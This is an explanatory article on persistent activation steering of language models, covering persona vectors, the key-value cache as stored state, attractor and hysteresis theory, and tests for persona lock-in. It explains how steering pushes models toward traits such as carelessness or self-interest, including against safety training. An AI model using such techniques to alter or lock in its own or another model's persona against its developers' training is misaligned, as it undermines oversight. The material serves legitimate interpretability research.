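# Persistent activation steering, attractors and persona lock-in in language models

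## Steering vectors, personas and where a language model can store a state

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves without retraining it or changing the prompt. The experimenter chooses a direction in the model's activation space, called a steering vector, and adds it to the model's internal activations as it runs. Some steering vectors correspond to character traits. Adding one can make the model's replies careless, nervous or outgoing, and subtracting it usually has the opposite effect.

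Persistent steering means adding the vector at every token for as long as the model generates. This changes the replies while the steering continues, but its longer-run effect is less clear. The model might settle into a stable character that persists after the steering stops, or the effect might end when the steering does. Which of these can happen depends on where a language model can store a state from one token to the next, and there are only a few such places.

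### One token through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which read and write text as tokens (words or fragments of words). *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) gives the sizes for GPT-2-small, a small, early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second list of 768 that marks the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

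GPT-2-small has twelve layers, and each does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, transforms what is there. Leaving out normalisation, the updates to the residual vector h are

h ← h + Attention(h, earlier tokens)

h ← h + MLP(h)

After the twelfth layer, the model converts h into one score for each token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

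Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this picture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and pointed out that layers only add to the stream, a property that steering relies on. Whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them writes its negative, which some neurons and attention heads may do. So a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 6 is still there at layer 12, barring such cancellation. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, and normalisation, as Pakniyat shows, discards the residual vector's overall length. An added vector of fixed size therefore has less effect when the residual vector is longer.

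Attention is the only step that links one token to another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) notes. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at each position. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, while a mask blocks later tokens, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values, applies another linear map, and adds the result to the current token's stream. GPT-2-small does this twelve times in parallel in every layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each.

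Because of the mask, later tokens cannot alter a token's keys and values, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. As Li, Wang and Chen (2026) describe in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, the model first processes the whole prompt and stores its keys and values. It then produces one token at a time, and each new token reads the entire cache and adds its own entry at every layer. By their figures, a model with 70 billion parameters stores about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens. Recording which token was chosen from the vocabulary takes only two or three bytes.

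Engineers mostly treat the cache as a way to save time. Pakniyat proves that it is also an exact internal state of the model, in the sense that control theorists give the term. If Xₙ is the cache after n tokens and w is the incoming token, then

Xₙ₊₁ = φ(Xₙ, w)

where the weights fix the function φ. The probabilities for the token after w also depend on Xₙ and w alone. Running a model does not change its weights, so only the text and the cache pass from one token to the next. The residual stream does not pass. Each token's stream starts afresh from the lookup tables, and all it leaves behind is its keys and values and whichever token the model drew.

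In ordinary use, the key-value cache holds no information beyond the text, since anyone with the text and the weights can recompute it. Under steering, the cache also depends on the steering vector, so the text and weights are no longer enough to recompute it.

### Building a persona vector and adding it

A persona is the character that a model's replies express. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant that users normally talk to. They are unsure how complete this account is. Persona vectors don't depend on the account being right, because building one requires only averaging the model's activations.

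Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced an automated recipe that starts from a trait's name and a short description. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, apply it to ten traits from the Big Five model of personality. A separate language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it, along with forty questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt while the experimenters record its residual stream. At a chosen layer, the persona vector is

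v = (mean h over replies with the trait) − (mean h over replies without it)

The experimenter uses the other twenty questions to test the vector. To steer the model, the experimenter replaces h with h + αv at that layer, at every token of the reply. α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers the model away from the trait.

This made-up example shows the arithmetic with three numbers instead of 768. Suppose two careless replies have average activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), and two careful replies have (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). The group means are (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3, −1, 0). The third entry of v is 0 because the third number varied between the two careless replies but had the same average in both groups. When the model writes new text, suppose h at the chosen layer is (2, 2, 1). With α = 0.5, steering adds (1.5, −0.5,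 0) to h, which gives (3.5, 1.5, 1). If h is (1, 2, 3) at the next token, adding the same vector gives (2.5, 1.5, 3).

The pushes do not add up in h from one token to the next. Each token's stream starts fresh and receives the vector once, so after a hundred tokens the stream at that layer has not moved by 100αv. Pushes can build up only indirectly, through steered entries in the cache and through the text. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) attributes "oversteering" to build-up across layers and tokens, where small repeated pushes compound and can spoil the writing.

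The effect of a given α on the replies varies widely by trait. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, score each trait from 0 to 100. Carelessness rose from 2.8 without steering to 83.8 at α = 1 and 96.2 at α = 2. Self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 12.6 and 20.8 at the same values of α, which Feng and colleagues attribute to resistance from safety training. Dependability started at 93.5, so it had almost no room to rise. These scores compare replies written with the vector on to replies written without steering, and don't measure what happens after the vector is turned off.

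Methods also differ in which tokens receive the vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) added it at only some positions. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues built their vectors from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the final answer letter. They added these vectors at every position after the user's prompt, which is persistent steering. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes adding the vector at all generated tokens as common practice.

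### Three sequences that share the name "trajectory"

Researchers who study language models as dynamical systems talk of trajectories and attractors, but they do not all mean the same sequence.

Some analyses follow one token up through the layers, which Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call a vertical trajectory in *Chaos in reason*. The residual stream carries over from each layer to the next, along with anything added to it. But the sequence stops after a fixed number of steps, twelve in GPT-2-small, and each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step. A vector that survives from layer 6 to layer 12 has lasted through only part of the computation for a single token, which is not evidence that a persona lasts.

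In the same terminology, a horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's hidden state at one fixed layer from each generated token to the next. Here the same weights apply at every step, and the sequence can run for thousands of steps, so it makes sense to ask about attractors. The cache and the text carry over from one step to the next. The plotted vector h is only a reading of that larger state, so two replies can pass through nearly the same h and then diverge because their caches differ. Pakniyat complains that control theorists routinely conflate the vertical and horizontal sequences.

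The layer equations also limit how many times an influence can pass from token to token through the cache alone. Attention at each layer reads keys and values that come from the layer below and passes its result upward, so the influence must move up at least one layer with each pass and soon runs out of layers. Later tokens can still read the steered entries directly while those entries remain stored, but the cache alone cannot renew the influence. A sampled token re-enters at the bottom layer, so any loop that sustains itself indefinitely has to run through the text.

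The longest sequence is the series of turns in a conversation. The transcript carries over from one turn to the next, up to the limit of the context window (1,024 tokens in GPT-2-small), beyond which the oldest text drops out. Whether the cache carries over depends on the server. Li and colleagues explain that some systems discard it after each request and recompute it from the transcript on the next turn. Other systems keep it. According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), the open-source serving program vLLM hashes the input in blocks, sixteen tokens long by default, and reuses the stored entries for any block whose hash matches.

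For an unsteered model, whether the server reuses or recomputes its stored keys and values affects only speed and cost. But if the steering vector is on during the first turn and off during the second, a server that reuses them lets the second turn read keys and values computed under steering. If the server recomputes them, steering can affect the second turn only through the wording of the first. In Pakniyat's account, a tool's output returns as text added to the context, so tools do not add another channel inside the model.

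### What the cache retains after a push

A steering vector added at a middle layer changes the key-value cache, because every later layer computes that token's keys and values from the altered residual stream, and the altered entries stay in the cache. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) treats the cache as the model's memory and lists activation steering among the methods that leave it unchanged. This is true only if the vector is added after the last layer has computed its keys and values.

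Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether such entries affect the model after steering stops. They used a fixed first exchange between a user and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. While the model built its cache for that exchange, they added a vector for a concept, such as love or death, at layers 21 to 42 of 64. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. With no further explanation, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also contained a document on how a model might access its earlier activations, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

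The result has weaknesses as evidence of introspection. Answers to trick questions unrelated to injection shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in Llama-3.3-70B the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Showing where the state was stored requires much less evidence. The words of the first exchange were identical with and without the vector, so the difference in the answers can only have come through the cache.

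Lindsey found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). If the experimenter inserts the word "bread" into Claude's response where it makes no sense, Claude says on the next turn that it was an accident. If the experimenter also injects a vector for bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepts the word as intended. A suitable question can reveal these traces, but they are much less than a persona, and in Qwen the trace hardly affected the answer by default.

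### Attractors, escape, reversal and lock-in

An attractor is a state, or a repeating set of states, to which nearby trajectories return under fixed rules and a fixed input. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end there. Steering's push is part of the input, so removing it changes the system, and a state that attracted the steered model may not attract the unsteered one. A resting state that exists only while a constant push lasts is a forced equilibrium, like the stretched position of a spring with a weight hanging from it. For the effect to persist after the push ends, the unsteered model must have two attractors under the same input, which is called bistability, and the push must have moved the model from one basin into the other. The model's state then depends on its past input as well as its current input, which is called hysteresis.

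Finding an attractor in a language model would be unsurprising on its own. Pakniyat proves that a model with a limited context window that always picks its most probable token must eventually repeat itself exactly, because the number of possible contexts is finite. For GPT-2-small that number has more than 4,800 digits, so the proof has no bearing on real conversations or on character. Models also usually sample their tokens at random, so a claim that a model "stays" in a persona is a claim about how often it does so over many runs, and for how long.

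Three more terms describe observed behaviour. Escape means that the model leaves the steered behaviour while steering is still on, for example by dropping a careless manner halfway through a reply. Reversibility means that the model returns to its earlier behaviour after steering ends, for example by dropping the careless manner only when α goes to zero. Lock-in means that a persona persists after steering ends and survives small disturbances, such as a change of subject.

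After the vector is removed, the model may return to its original behavior, stay in the steered persona, or go somewhere else, such as a third persona or a loop of repeated phrases. The outcome depends on what the experimenter leaves in place. A model with fifty careless sentences of its own in the transcript may stay careless just because it is continuing that text, as it might if someone had pasted the sentences in. The experimenter can test this by rebuilding the cache from the transcript without the vector. Any carelessness that remains comes from the words, and the rest was stored in the cache. If the experimenter also deletes everything written since the steering began, the model returns exactly to its starting state, because its weights never changed.

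## What attractor theory predicts when a constant push is applied and removed

How a system behaves after a push ends depends on how it behaves without one. This is easiest to see in small systems, where we can work out every step by hand. The standard starting point is a model of memory from the 1980s.

### Hopfield's network and its energy

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory made of N simple neurons. Each neuron i has a value Vᵢ of 1 (on) or 0 (off), and Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j. At random times, each neuron adds up its input from the others, Σⱼ TᵢⱼVⱼ, and turns on if the total is above a threshold or off if it is below.

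The connections hold the memories. For each pattern he wanted to store, Hopfield added 1 to Tᵢⱼ if neurons i and j had the same value in the pattern, and subtracted 1 if they had different values. He then defined an energy

E = −½ Σ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ

where the sum runs over all i and j that differ. With thresholds at zero and connections equally strong in both directions, no switch ever raises E. So the network moves downhill until no single switch can lower E any further. Those resting places are its attractors, and the memory works if they coincide with the stored patterns.

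Hopfield measured the basins of attraction by corrupting a stored pattern and letting the network run. With 30 neurons and five patterns, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when at most five neurons were wrong, and about 20% of the time when twelve were wrong. From random starts, about 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or in one with every neuron's value reversed. Another 10% ended in stable states that had not been stored and had no obvious meaning. Recall broke down once the number of patterns passed about 0.15 times the number of neurons.

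### How a constant input tilts the energy

A steering vector corresponds to a constant outside input. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) gives each neuron such an input, Iᵢ, which adds −Σ IᵢVᵢ to the energy. The energy still decreases over time, so the network also comes to rest under a constant push. But the input lowers the energy of states aligned with it relative to other states.

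A network of four neurons, each with value +1 or −1, stores one pattern, and a push of strength b drives each neuron towards its value in that pattern. If m is the number of neurons that match the pattern minus the number that don't, the energy is E = 2 − m²/2 − bm.

| Neurons matching the pattern | E at b = 0 | E at b = 1 | E at b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6 | −10 | −22 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −8 |
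| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | −6 | −2 | 10 |

Suppose the network starts in the mirror image, where no neurons match the pattern. At b = 0, this state is a valley as deep as the pattern's. At b = 1, the valley is shallower, but switching any one neuron would raise the energy from −2 to 2, so the network stays there. At b = 4, every switch towards the pattern lowers the energy, so the network moves all the way to the pattern. The threshold is b = 3, where the push on a neuron equals the combined pull of the other three. If the push is then removed, the energies return to those in the b = 0 column, and the network stays in the pattern because it is a valley there too.

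Both pushes acted on the same network, but only the stronger one changed it permanently. Two one-variable systems show why.

### A push that leaves nothing behind

Let a number x change at each step according to

x′ = 0.8x + b

where x′ is the next value. With b = 0, x loses a fifth of its size at every step and dies away to 0. With b = 1 and a start at 0, it goes to 1, 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95, and keeps rising towards the point where gain and loss balance. That point satisfies x = 0.8x + 1, so it is 5.

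While the push is on, 5 is an attractor. If a disturbance moves x to 9, it returns toward 5 through 8.2 and 7.56, and every other starting value also leads to 5. When the push stops, x falls from 5 to 4, 3.2 and 2.56, and after 20 steps it is 0.06. The resting state at 5 was a forced equilibrium, and its recovery from disturbances during the push did not show that it would disappear afterward.

With more variables, x and b become vectors and a matrix A replaces 0.8, which puts the resting point at (I − A)⁻¹b. As long as repeated multiplication by A shrinks every vector to zero, each push has exactly one resting point, and doubling the push doubles that point's distance from zero. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (Millidge, 2025) works through a well-known case, personalized PageRank, which ranks web pages around one user's interests.

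A state that decays slowly can look permanent. Under the push, the rule x′ = 0.99x + 0.05 also settles at 5, but 20 steps after the push ends x is still 4.1, and it takes 69 steps to fall by half. Ecologists have the same difficulty with lakes and reefs. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) report in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* that some researchers attribute sudden shifts in shallow lakes to slow transients or outside disturbances, while others attribute them to two stable states.

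Raising the factor to exactly 1 gives x′ = x + b, so the full effect of a push remains after the push ends. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) describes how the brain circuit that holds the eyes in position behaves almost this way. A brief command moves the circuit's activity to a new level, and the activity stays there after the command ends, even in the dark. This works only if feedback precisely cancels the decay. Because every level is equally stable, nothing corrects random errors in the level, and they accumulate. Such a state persists after the push but isn't locked in, since a small disturbance moves it permanently.

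### A push that flips a switch

The second rule bends the feedback:

x′ = tanh(2x + b)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. When b = 0, the system has two stable resting states, near −0.957 and +0.957, and an unstable one at 0. A small displacement from either stable state shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step.

In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) used this rule, with an adjustable weight w in place of the 2, as a neuron that stores one bit in the sign of x. They reported that when w is above 1, an input changes the sign if and only if it exceeds a critical value and lasts long enough.

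When a constant push of b = 0.4 is applied to a state at −0.957, the state moves to −0.908, −0.889 and −0.880 and settles at about −0.87. After the push is removed, it moves to −0.941, then −0.955, and returns to −0.957, so this shift is as reversible as the one in the first example.

With b = 0.6, x rises slowly at first, through −0.87, −0.81 and −0.77, and takes several more steps to pass −0.6. It then speeds up, reaching −0.15 after eleven steps, 0.30 after twelve and 0.98 after fourteen. When the push ends, x settles at +0.957. The push must last at least twelve steps for this to happen. If it ends after eleven, x is still negative and returns to −0.957.

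Bengio and colleagues gave no formula for the critical input, but it takes only a few lines to derive. A resting state satisfies x = tanh(2x + b), or

b = artanh(x) − 2x

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Between x = −1 and x = 0, the right-hand side climbs from minus infinity to a maximum and then falls back to 0. So for a small positive b there are two negative resting states, a stable one to the left of the maximum and an unstable one to the right. As b grows they approach each other, and at the maximum they merge and vanish. The maximum lies where the derivative is zero:

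1/(1 − x²) − 2 = 0, so x = −1/√2 ≈ −0.707

b* = √2 − artanh(1/√2) ≈ 1.414 − 0.881 = 0.533

When the push is above 0.533, no negative resting state remains, so x must move to the positive one. Hopfield saw the same kind of merger in his 1984 network when he made the neurons' response less steep. The valleys disappeared one at a time, each merging with a neighbouring saddle point, the lowest pass out of the valley.

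For any weight w above 1, the same steps give

b* = √(w(w − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/w)

which is 0.078 for w = 1.25 and 1.30 for w = 3. Stronger feedback therefore makes a state harder to dislodge. At w = 1 or below, each b has only one resting state, and no push leaves a permanent mark.

After x jumps to the positive state at b = 0.533, it stays there until b falls below −0.533, by symmetry. Between these two thresholds, x can be in either state, depending on its history. This is called hysteresis. Lock-in need not be permanent, because a strong enough push in the opposite direction returns x to the negative state.

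A constant push below the threshold makes it easier for a separate disturbance to tip the system. At b = 0 the basins meet at x = 0, so only a jolt of more than 0.957 can carry x out of the negative basin. At b = 0.4 the boundary has moved to −0.43 and the resting state to −0.87, so a jolt of 0.45 is enough. Paige and colleagues distinguish tipping caused by a changed parameter from tipping caused by noise, and here both contribute. Once x has settled in the positive state, returning b to 0 does not bring it back.

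### Constant vectors, pulls and retrieved anchors

Adding a constant vector is only one way to push. An experimenter can also pull the state towards a target y by adding λ(y − x), which weakens as x gets closer to y. Or the target can come from a store of vectors, looked up by similarity to the current state, which makes it a retrieved anchor. Applied to the forgetful rule x′ = 0.8x, the three behave differently while they are on:

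| Added at each step | Resting state while on | Does the start matter? | After it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1 | 5 | No | Decays to 0 |
| Pull: 0.5(1 − x) | 0.71 | No | Decays to 0 |
| Retrieved anchor: 0.5(r(x) − x), with r(x) = tanh(2x) | −0.59 or 0.59 | Yes | Decays to 0 |

A constant vector adds the same amount whatever the state is, so its derivative with respect to the state is zero. Jones (2026) makes this point in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, which analyzes a language model that reads its own averaged output. In a linear system, a constant vector therefore moves the resting state but cannot create a second one. In the tanh example, b changes how fast disturbances grow or shrink only by moving x to a steeper or flatter part of the curve.

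A pull moves the system and also makes it recover faster. In the table, the distance from the resting state shrinks to 30% of its previous value at each step, compared with 80% under the constant push. The state still stops short of the target because the decay towards 0 continues. If the pull is too strong, the state overshoots, and above λ = 1.8 the swings grow at every step.

A pull can also fail where a constant push equal to the pull's initial strength would succeed. In x′ = tanh(2x + λ(1 − x)), with λ = 0.3 and x starting at −0.957, the pull is initially 0.587, above the threshold of 0.533. But it weakens as x rises, and x settles at −0.75. When the pull stops, x returns to −0.957.

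The retrieved anchor in the table comes from a newer version of Hopfield's network. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, let the state ξ be a vector of ordinary numbers and updated it by

ξ′ = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

The columns of X are the stored vectors. The update takes the inner product of the state with each of them, uses a softmax to turn these similarities into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the stored vectors. A larger β puts more weight on the closest match. This update also lowers an energy function.

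Suppose the store holds just two one-dimensional vectors, +1 and −1. The weighted average is then

(e^(βx) − e^(−βx)) / (e^(βx) + e^(−βx)) = tanh(βx)

so at β = 2 the lookup is exactly the switch from the last example with b = 0. Starting from x = 0.1, the first lookup gives +1 a weight of 60% and returns 0.20. The second gives it 69% and returns 0.38, and the third gives it 82% and returns 0.64. Each lookup moves the state towards the vector with the most weight, which gives that vector more weight next time. A slight initial lean grows in this way until x reaches 0.957.

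This depends on a sharp lookup. At β = 0.5 the weights stay too even, and the state ends at 0, the average of the two stored vectors, wherever it starts. Ramsauer and colleagues also found intermediate resting states, close to the average of a group of similar vectors. If the store contains several similar personas, the state could stay near a blend of them.

*Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) writes the update with a step size γ, as ξ − γ(ξ − X softmax(βXᵀξ)). The γ term is the pull λ(y − x) with a target that depends on the state, and the last row of the table adds this pull to 0.8x. The rule alone has one attractor and retains nothing about the starting state, but adding the store gives it two attractors, and the starting state determines which one it reaches. Both of these attractors vanish when the lookups stop. A retrieval system can therefore show real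 bistability that belongs to the model and the store together and that the model alone lacks.

Similarity search creates this loop only if the results change the next query. Millidge describes retrieval-augmented generation, which finds stored text similar to a query and adds it to the prompt, as a Hopfield network that keeps only the k best matches. Each search is a single update of that network.

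### Where transformers fit the theory badly

Ramsauer and colleagues showed that their Hopfield update, with learned matrices added, is the attention step of a transformer. This doesn't imply that a transformer's activations settle at an energy minimum. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) obtains the equivalence for a single attention head whose projection matrices are all the identity. In a trained model the query, key and value matrices differ, so the output of one attention step is not a new query to the same stored patterns. Each layer also performs only one update before the next layer applies different matrices. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, approximate a stack of layers by one contracting map applied repeatedly, but this is a hypothesis they fit to data and doesn't follow from the Hopfield result.

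The original energy argument also requires connections to be equally strong in both directions, and nothing in a transformer guarantees this. When Hopfield tried random unequal connections with 30 neurons, the network usually still came to rest, but it sometimes alternated between two states or wandered around a small region. Khona and Fiete write that cycles and chaos are the normal outcome in large networks with strong unequal connections. So if a steered model has an attractor, it may be a repeating loop of text or something more irregular rather than a steady character.

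The weights stay the same from one token to the next, but the context grows. A transcript of 501 tokens is a different state from one of 500, so the full state cannot stop changing until the context window is full. Jones avoids this problem by fixing the prompt and input length, and warns that ordinary generation with a growing context is a different system. To apply the theory to ordinary generation, a researcher has to use a summary, such as a trait score for each reply, that leaves out most of the state.

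The growing transcript also makes it harder to separate the state from the push, because steered replies stay in it and can keep pushing the model after the vector is removed. A persona that survives through these replies is a case of hysteresis if they count as part of the state, but a forced equilibrium if they count as input, since the text then supplies the force. Paige and colleagues point out that the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a state variable or a parameter. It seems most natural to treat the model's own replies as state and the user's messages as input, but any claim of lock-in should state which choice it makes.

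Sampling adds noise. Hopfield noted in 1982 that a random force turns resting points into small regions whose stability is "not absolute", and Khona and Fiete add that noise can eventually drive a system out of an attractor. In a language model the noise is also coarse, because a small change in the residual stream may either leave the next token unchanged or replace it with a different one, which then becomes part of the context for every later token. The theory of small disturbances is of little use when the token changes.

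### Four tests for lock-in

Ecologists have long argued about what proves that a lake or a forest has two stable states. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, reviewed 35 experiments that could have shown whether a particular system had two stable states. Thirteen found two, eight found only one, and 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Ten of the 13 positive results came from the laboratory, although laboratory and field experiments were about equally common. Their tests apply to personas with little change.

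1. The persona returns after a disturbance. An experimenter can change the subject or insert a few sentences in another voice and see whether the persona comes back. The steering vector has to be off, since x′ = 0.8x + 1 also recovers while its push is on. Khona and Fiete call such recovery necessary but not sufficient, because an outside input that confines the activity produces it too. A system prompt that asks for the persona would do the same.

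2. The outcome depends on the starting state. Two copies of the model with the same current input, one steered earlier and one not, should end up in different personas and stay there. The input really has to be the same. Paige and colleagues describe satellite data in which tropical tree cover falls into two groups, forest and savanna, at similar rainfall. Critics reply that other differences between the sites may explain the groups. In the same way, two clusters of personas across different prompts would be weak evidence. Schröder and colleagues also accept identical copies that split into two lasting groups by chance, which sampling makes easy to try.

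3. The thresholds differ on the way up and on the way down. The experimenter raises the steering strength until the persona appears, then lowers it until the persona disappears. This has to happen within one continuing conversation, because a fresh start at each strength erases the history that the test is looking for. It also has to go slowly. The rule x′ = 0.99x + b has no second state, but it lags behind a changing push and so gives different readings on the way up and down. That gap closes as the sweep slows, while the gap between −0.533 and 0.533 in the tanh example remains.

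4. The persona persists after the push is removed. Khona and Fiete treat persistence without the input that selected the state as the essential sign of an attractor. How long to wait is a matter of judgement. Schröder and colleagues required each state to last until every organism present at the start had been replaced by another. A comparable standard for a language model would be to continue until all the text written under steering has dropped out of the context window.

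No single test is enough. The rule x′ = x + b passes the second and fourth tests but fails the first, and a model with a retrieval system can pass the first three as long as the lookups continue.

Experiments on mice are an example of stronger evidence. Khona and Fiete describe a task in which a mouse receives a cue for one of two actions and must wait about a second before responding. During the wait, with the cue gone, activity in a premotor area of the brain moves towards one of two states. When experimenters disturbed that activity, it either recovered or jumped to the other state, and after a jump the mouse chose the wrong action.

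## Measurements inside one forward pass: clustering and recovery from a push

Several papers that describe a concept or persona as an attractor in a language model measured only a single forward pass, the run through the layers that produces the next token. These measurements can show whether the layers bring the activations for different inputs closer together and whether they undo a push to those activations, both of which affect how much of a steering vector reaches the output. They can't show whether a persona lasts from one sentence to the next.

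### Prompts about one subject converge

Chytas and Singh gave Meta's 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share few words, but by layer 24 their hidden states were almost the same. Prompts about Star Wars formed a separate cluster. Prompts on other subjects clustered at other layers, with books at layer 18, programming languages at 19 and natural languages at 27.

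They explain this with iterated function systems, which are best known for producing fractals. Such a system is a finite set of contractive maps, which are functions that bring any two points closer together by at least some fixed factor. You apply every map to every point, collect the results and repeat. The collection approaches the same set whatever points you start with, and that set is the system's attractor.

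Suppose each round applies two maps, x/3 and x/3 + 2/3, to every point in a collection. Starting from 0 gives {0, 2/3} after one round and {0, 2/9, 2/3, 8/9} after two. Starting from 1 gives {1/3, 1} and then {1/9, 1/3, 7/9, 1}. After two rounds, each point in one collection can be paired with a point in the other that is 1/9 away, and each further round reduces that gap to a third of its previous size.

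On this account the layers act as the contractive maps, and each concept has its own attractor. The evidence is that the average distance between prompts about one concept is much smaller at the chosen layer than at layer 0. Chytas and Singh also fitted a simple map to each concept,

φ(V) = MV + t

where the matrix M has to be contractive. They looked for the M, the t and the number of repetitions that best carry the layer-0 states to where the model actually puts them.

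However, a good fit adds little to what the distances already show, because any tight cluster allows one. A map with M set to zero and t set to the cluster's average satisfies the constraint and sends every prompt to that average in one step, with an error no larger than the cluster's spread. Fitting each concept separately also fails to show that one model has several attractors, which would require a single rule that produces them all. A contractive map of this form has exactly one resting point, so the four fictional worlds need four maps, while the real model sends all four through the same layers.

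The choice of layer matters too. Chytas and Singh picked the layer where the distance between concepts most exceeded the spread within them. Under a fixed rule, states that have reached an attractor stay there at every later step, but a measurement at that one layer doesn't show whether these states stay in place through later layers.

Chytas and Singh's practical methods are mostly activation steering, though they use a different name for it. They average the hidden states for a concept and add or subtract the result at every generated token. Subtracting the toxicity average at layer 16, for instance, lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7. They also applied persistent steering to models that describe images, which sometimes invent objects. They suspect that such a model starts near a "visual attractor" and drifts towards a text-only one. To counter this, they stored the visual vector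 from the first generated token as an anchor and added it again at every later token, which reduced the inventions. If they are right about the drift, the visual state did not sustain itself, because it had to be reinforced at every step.

### Eight versions of one identity document

Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, applied the same idea to a persona. A 609-word document, mostly in Russian, defines an agent called YAR by describing its drives, its way of reasoning, its memory and its user. Vasilenko rewrote the document by hand seven times, changing the wording and layout but keeping the content, and wrote seven documents of similar length and format for other agents, such as a legal advisor and a fitness coach. Vasilenko ran each document through Llama 3.1 8B once, averaged the hidden states over all its tokens, and compared the averages by cosine distance, which is one minus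 the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A distance of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means they are at a right angle. Vasilenko used Google's Gemma 2 9B as a second model.

| Layer | Llama, same identity | Llama, different identities | Gemma, same identity | Gemma, different identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 0.0035 | 0.0107 |
| 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 0.0032 | 0.0082 |
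| 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 0.0027 | 0.0075 |

At layer 24 of Llama, the eight versions of the YAR document were about three times closer to one another than to the other agents' documents. Shared formatting explains only part of this. Vasilenko wrote three more documents that used YAR's headings and command vocabulary but described a different agent, and at that layer they were still 0.0182 away from the YAR versions.

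The distance between versions of the same identity fell from layer 8 to layer 24, which Vasilenko interprets as convergence towards an attractor. But documents for different agents also moved closer together. In Gemma, the distance between them fell by 30%, compared with 23% for versions of the same identity, so the convergence in Gemma was not specific to identity.

Less elaborate personas cluster too. Vasilenko paraphrased the document of one control agent, a financial analyst called Sigma, and those versions clustered at 0.0084 in layer 24 of Llama. YAR's cluster was a little tighter, but its document was about four times as long. Vasilenko also measured how far various texts lie from the centre of the YAR cluster. A neutral prompt was at 0.762 and the YAR document itself at 0.006. An early draft of Vasilenko's paper, which describes YAR without giving the document, was at 0.268. That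 covers 65% of the gap, which Vasilenko takes as a partial activation of the identity. However, an unrelated paper about protein folding covered 55%, so most of the draft's movement towards the cluster had nothing to do with YAR.

The effect also vanished when the last token's hidden state was used instead of the average. Distances at layer 8 were then 0.234 within the identity and 0.238 between identities, and shortening the documents did not change the result. This matters because the model uses the last token's state to produce its next word. Vasilenko attributes the result to the last token mostly carrying information about what comes next, while the identity is spread over the whole document. That seems plausible, and it is consistent with the persona being stored in the cached keys and values of the document's tokens. But if the document stays in the context, the model keeps reading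 it and does not need an attractor to stay in character.

In a small experiment on how steering affects behaviour, Vasilenko took the direction from the other agents' average to YAR's at layer 24, scaled it to length 1, and added it at strengths from 5 to 20 with no system prompt. Llama answered five questions, and a keyword check awarded up to five points per answer. The unsteered model scored 7 out of 25, the model with the full YAR document in its prompt scored 10, and the steered model scored 9 at strength 5. The two extra points match the gain on one criterion, mentions of memory across sessions. At strength 10 the score fell back to 7, and at 20 it fell to 2 and the text was incoherent. Vasilenko suggests that the stronger pushes overshot the attractor. But if the region pulled states in, some of that overshoot should correct itself. A two-point difference on a keyword count is weak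 evidence either way, and Vasilenko calls the experiment exploratory.

### Why a tight cluster does not show attraction

Marbles grouped in the middle of a flat table form a cluster, but if you nudge one, it stays where you pushed it. In a bowl, it would roll back. You can't tell which surface the marbles are on just from their positions at rest.

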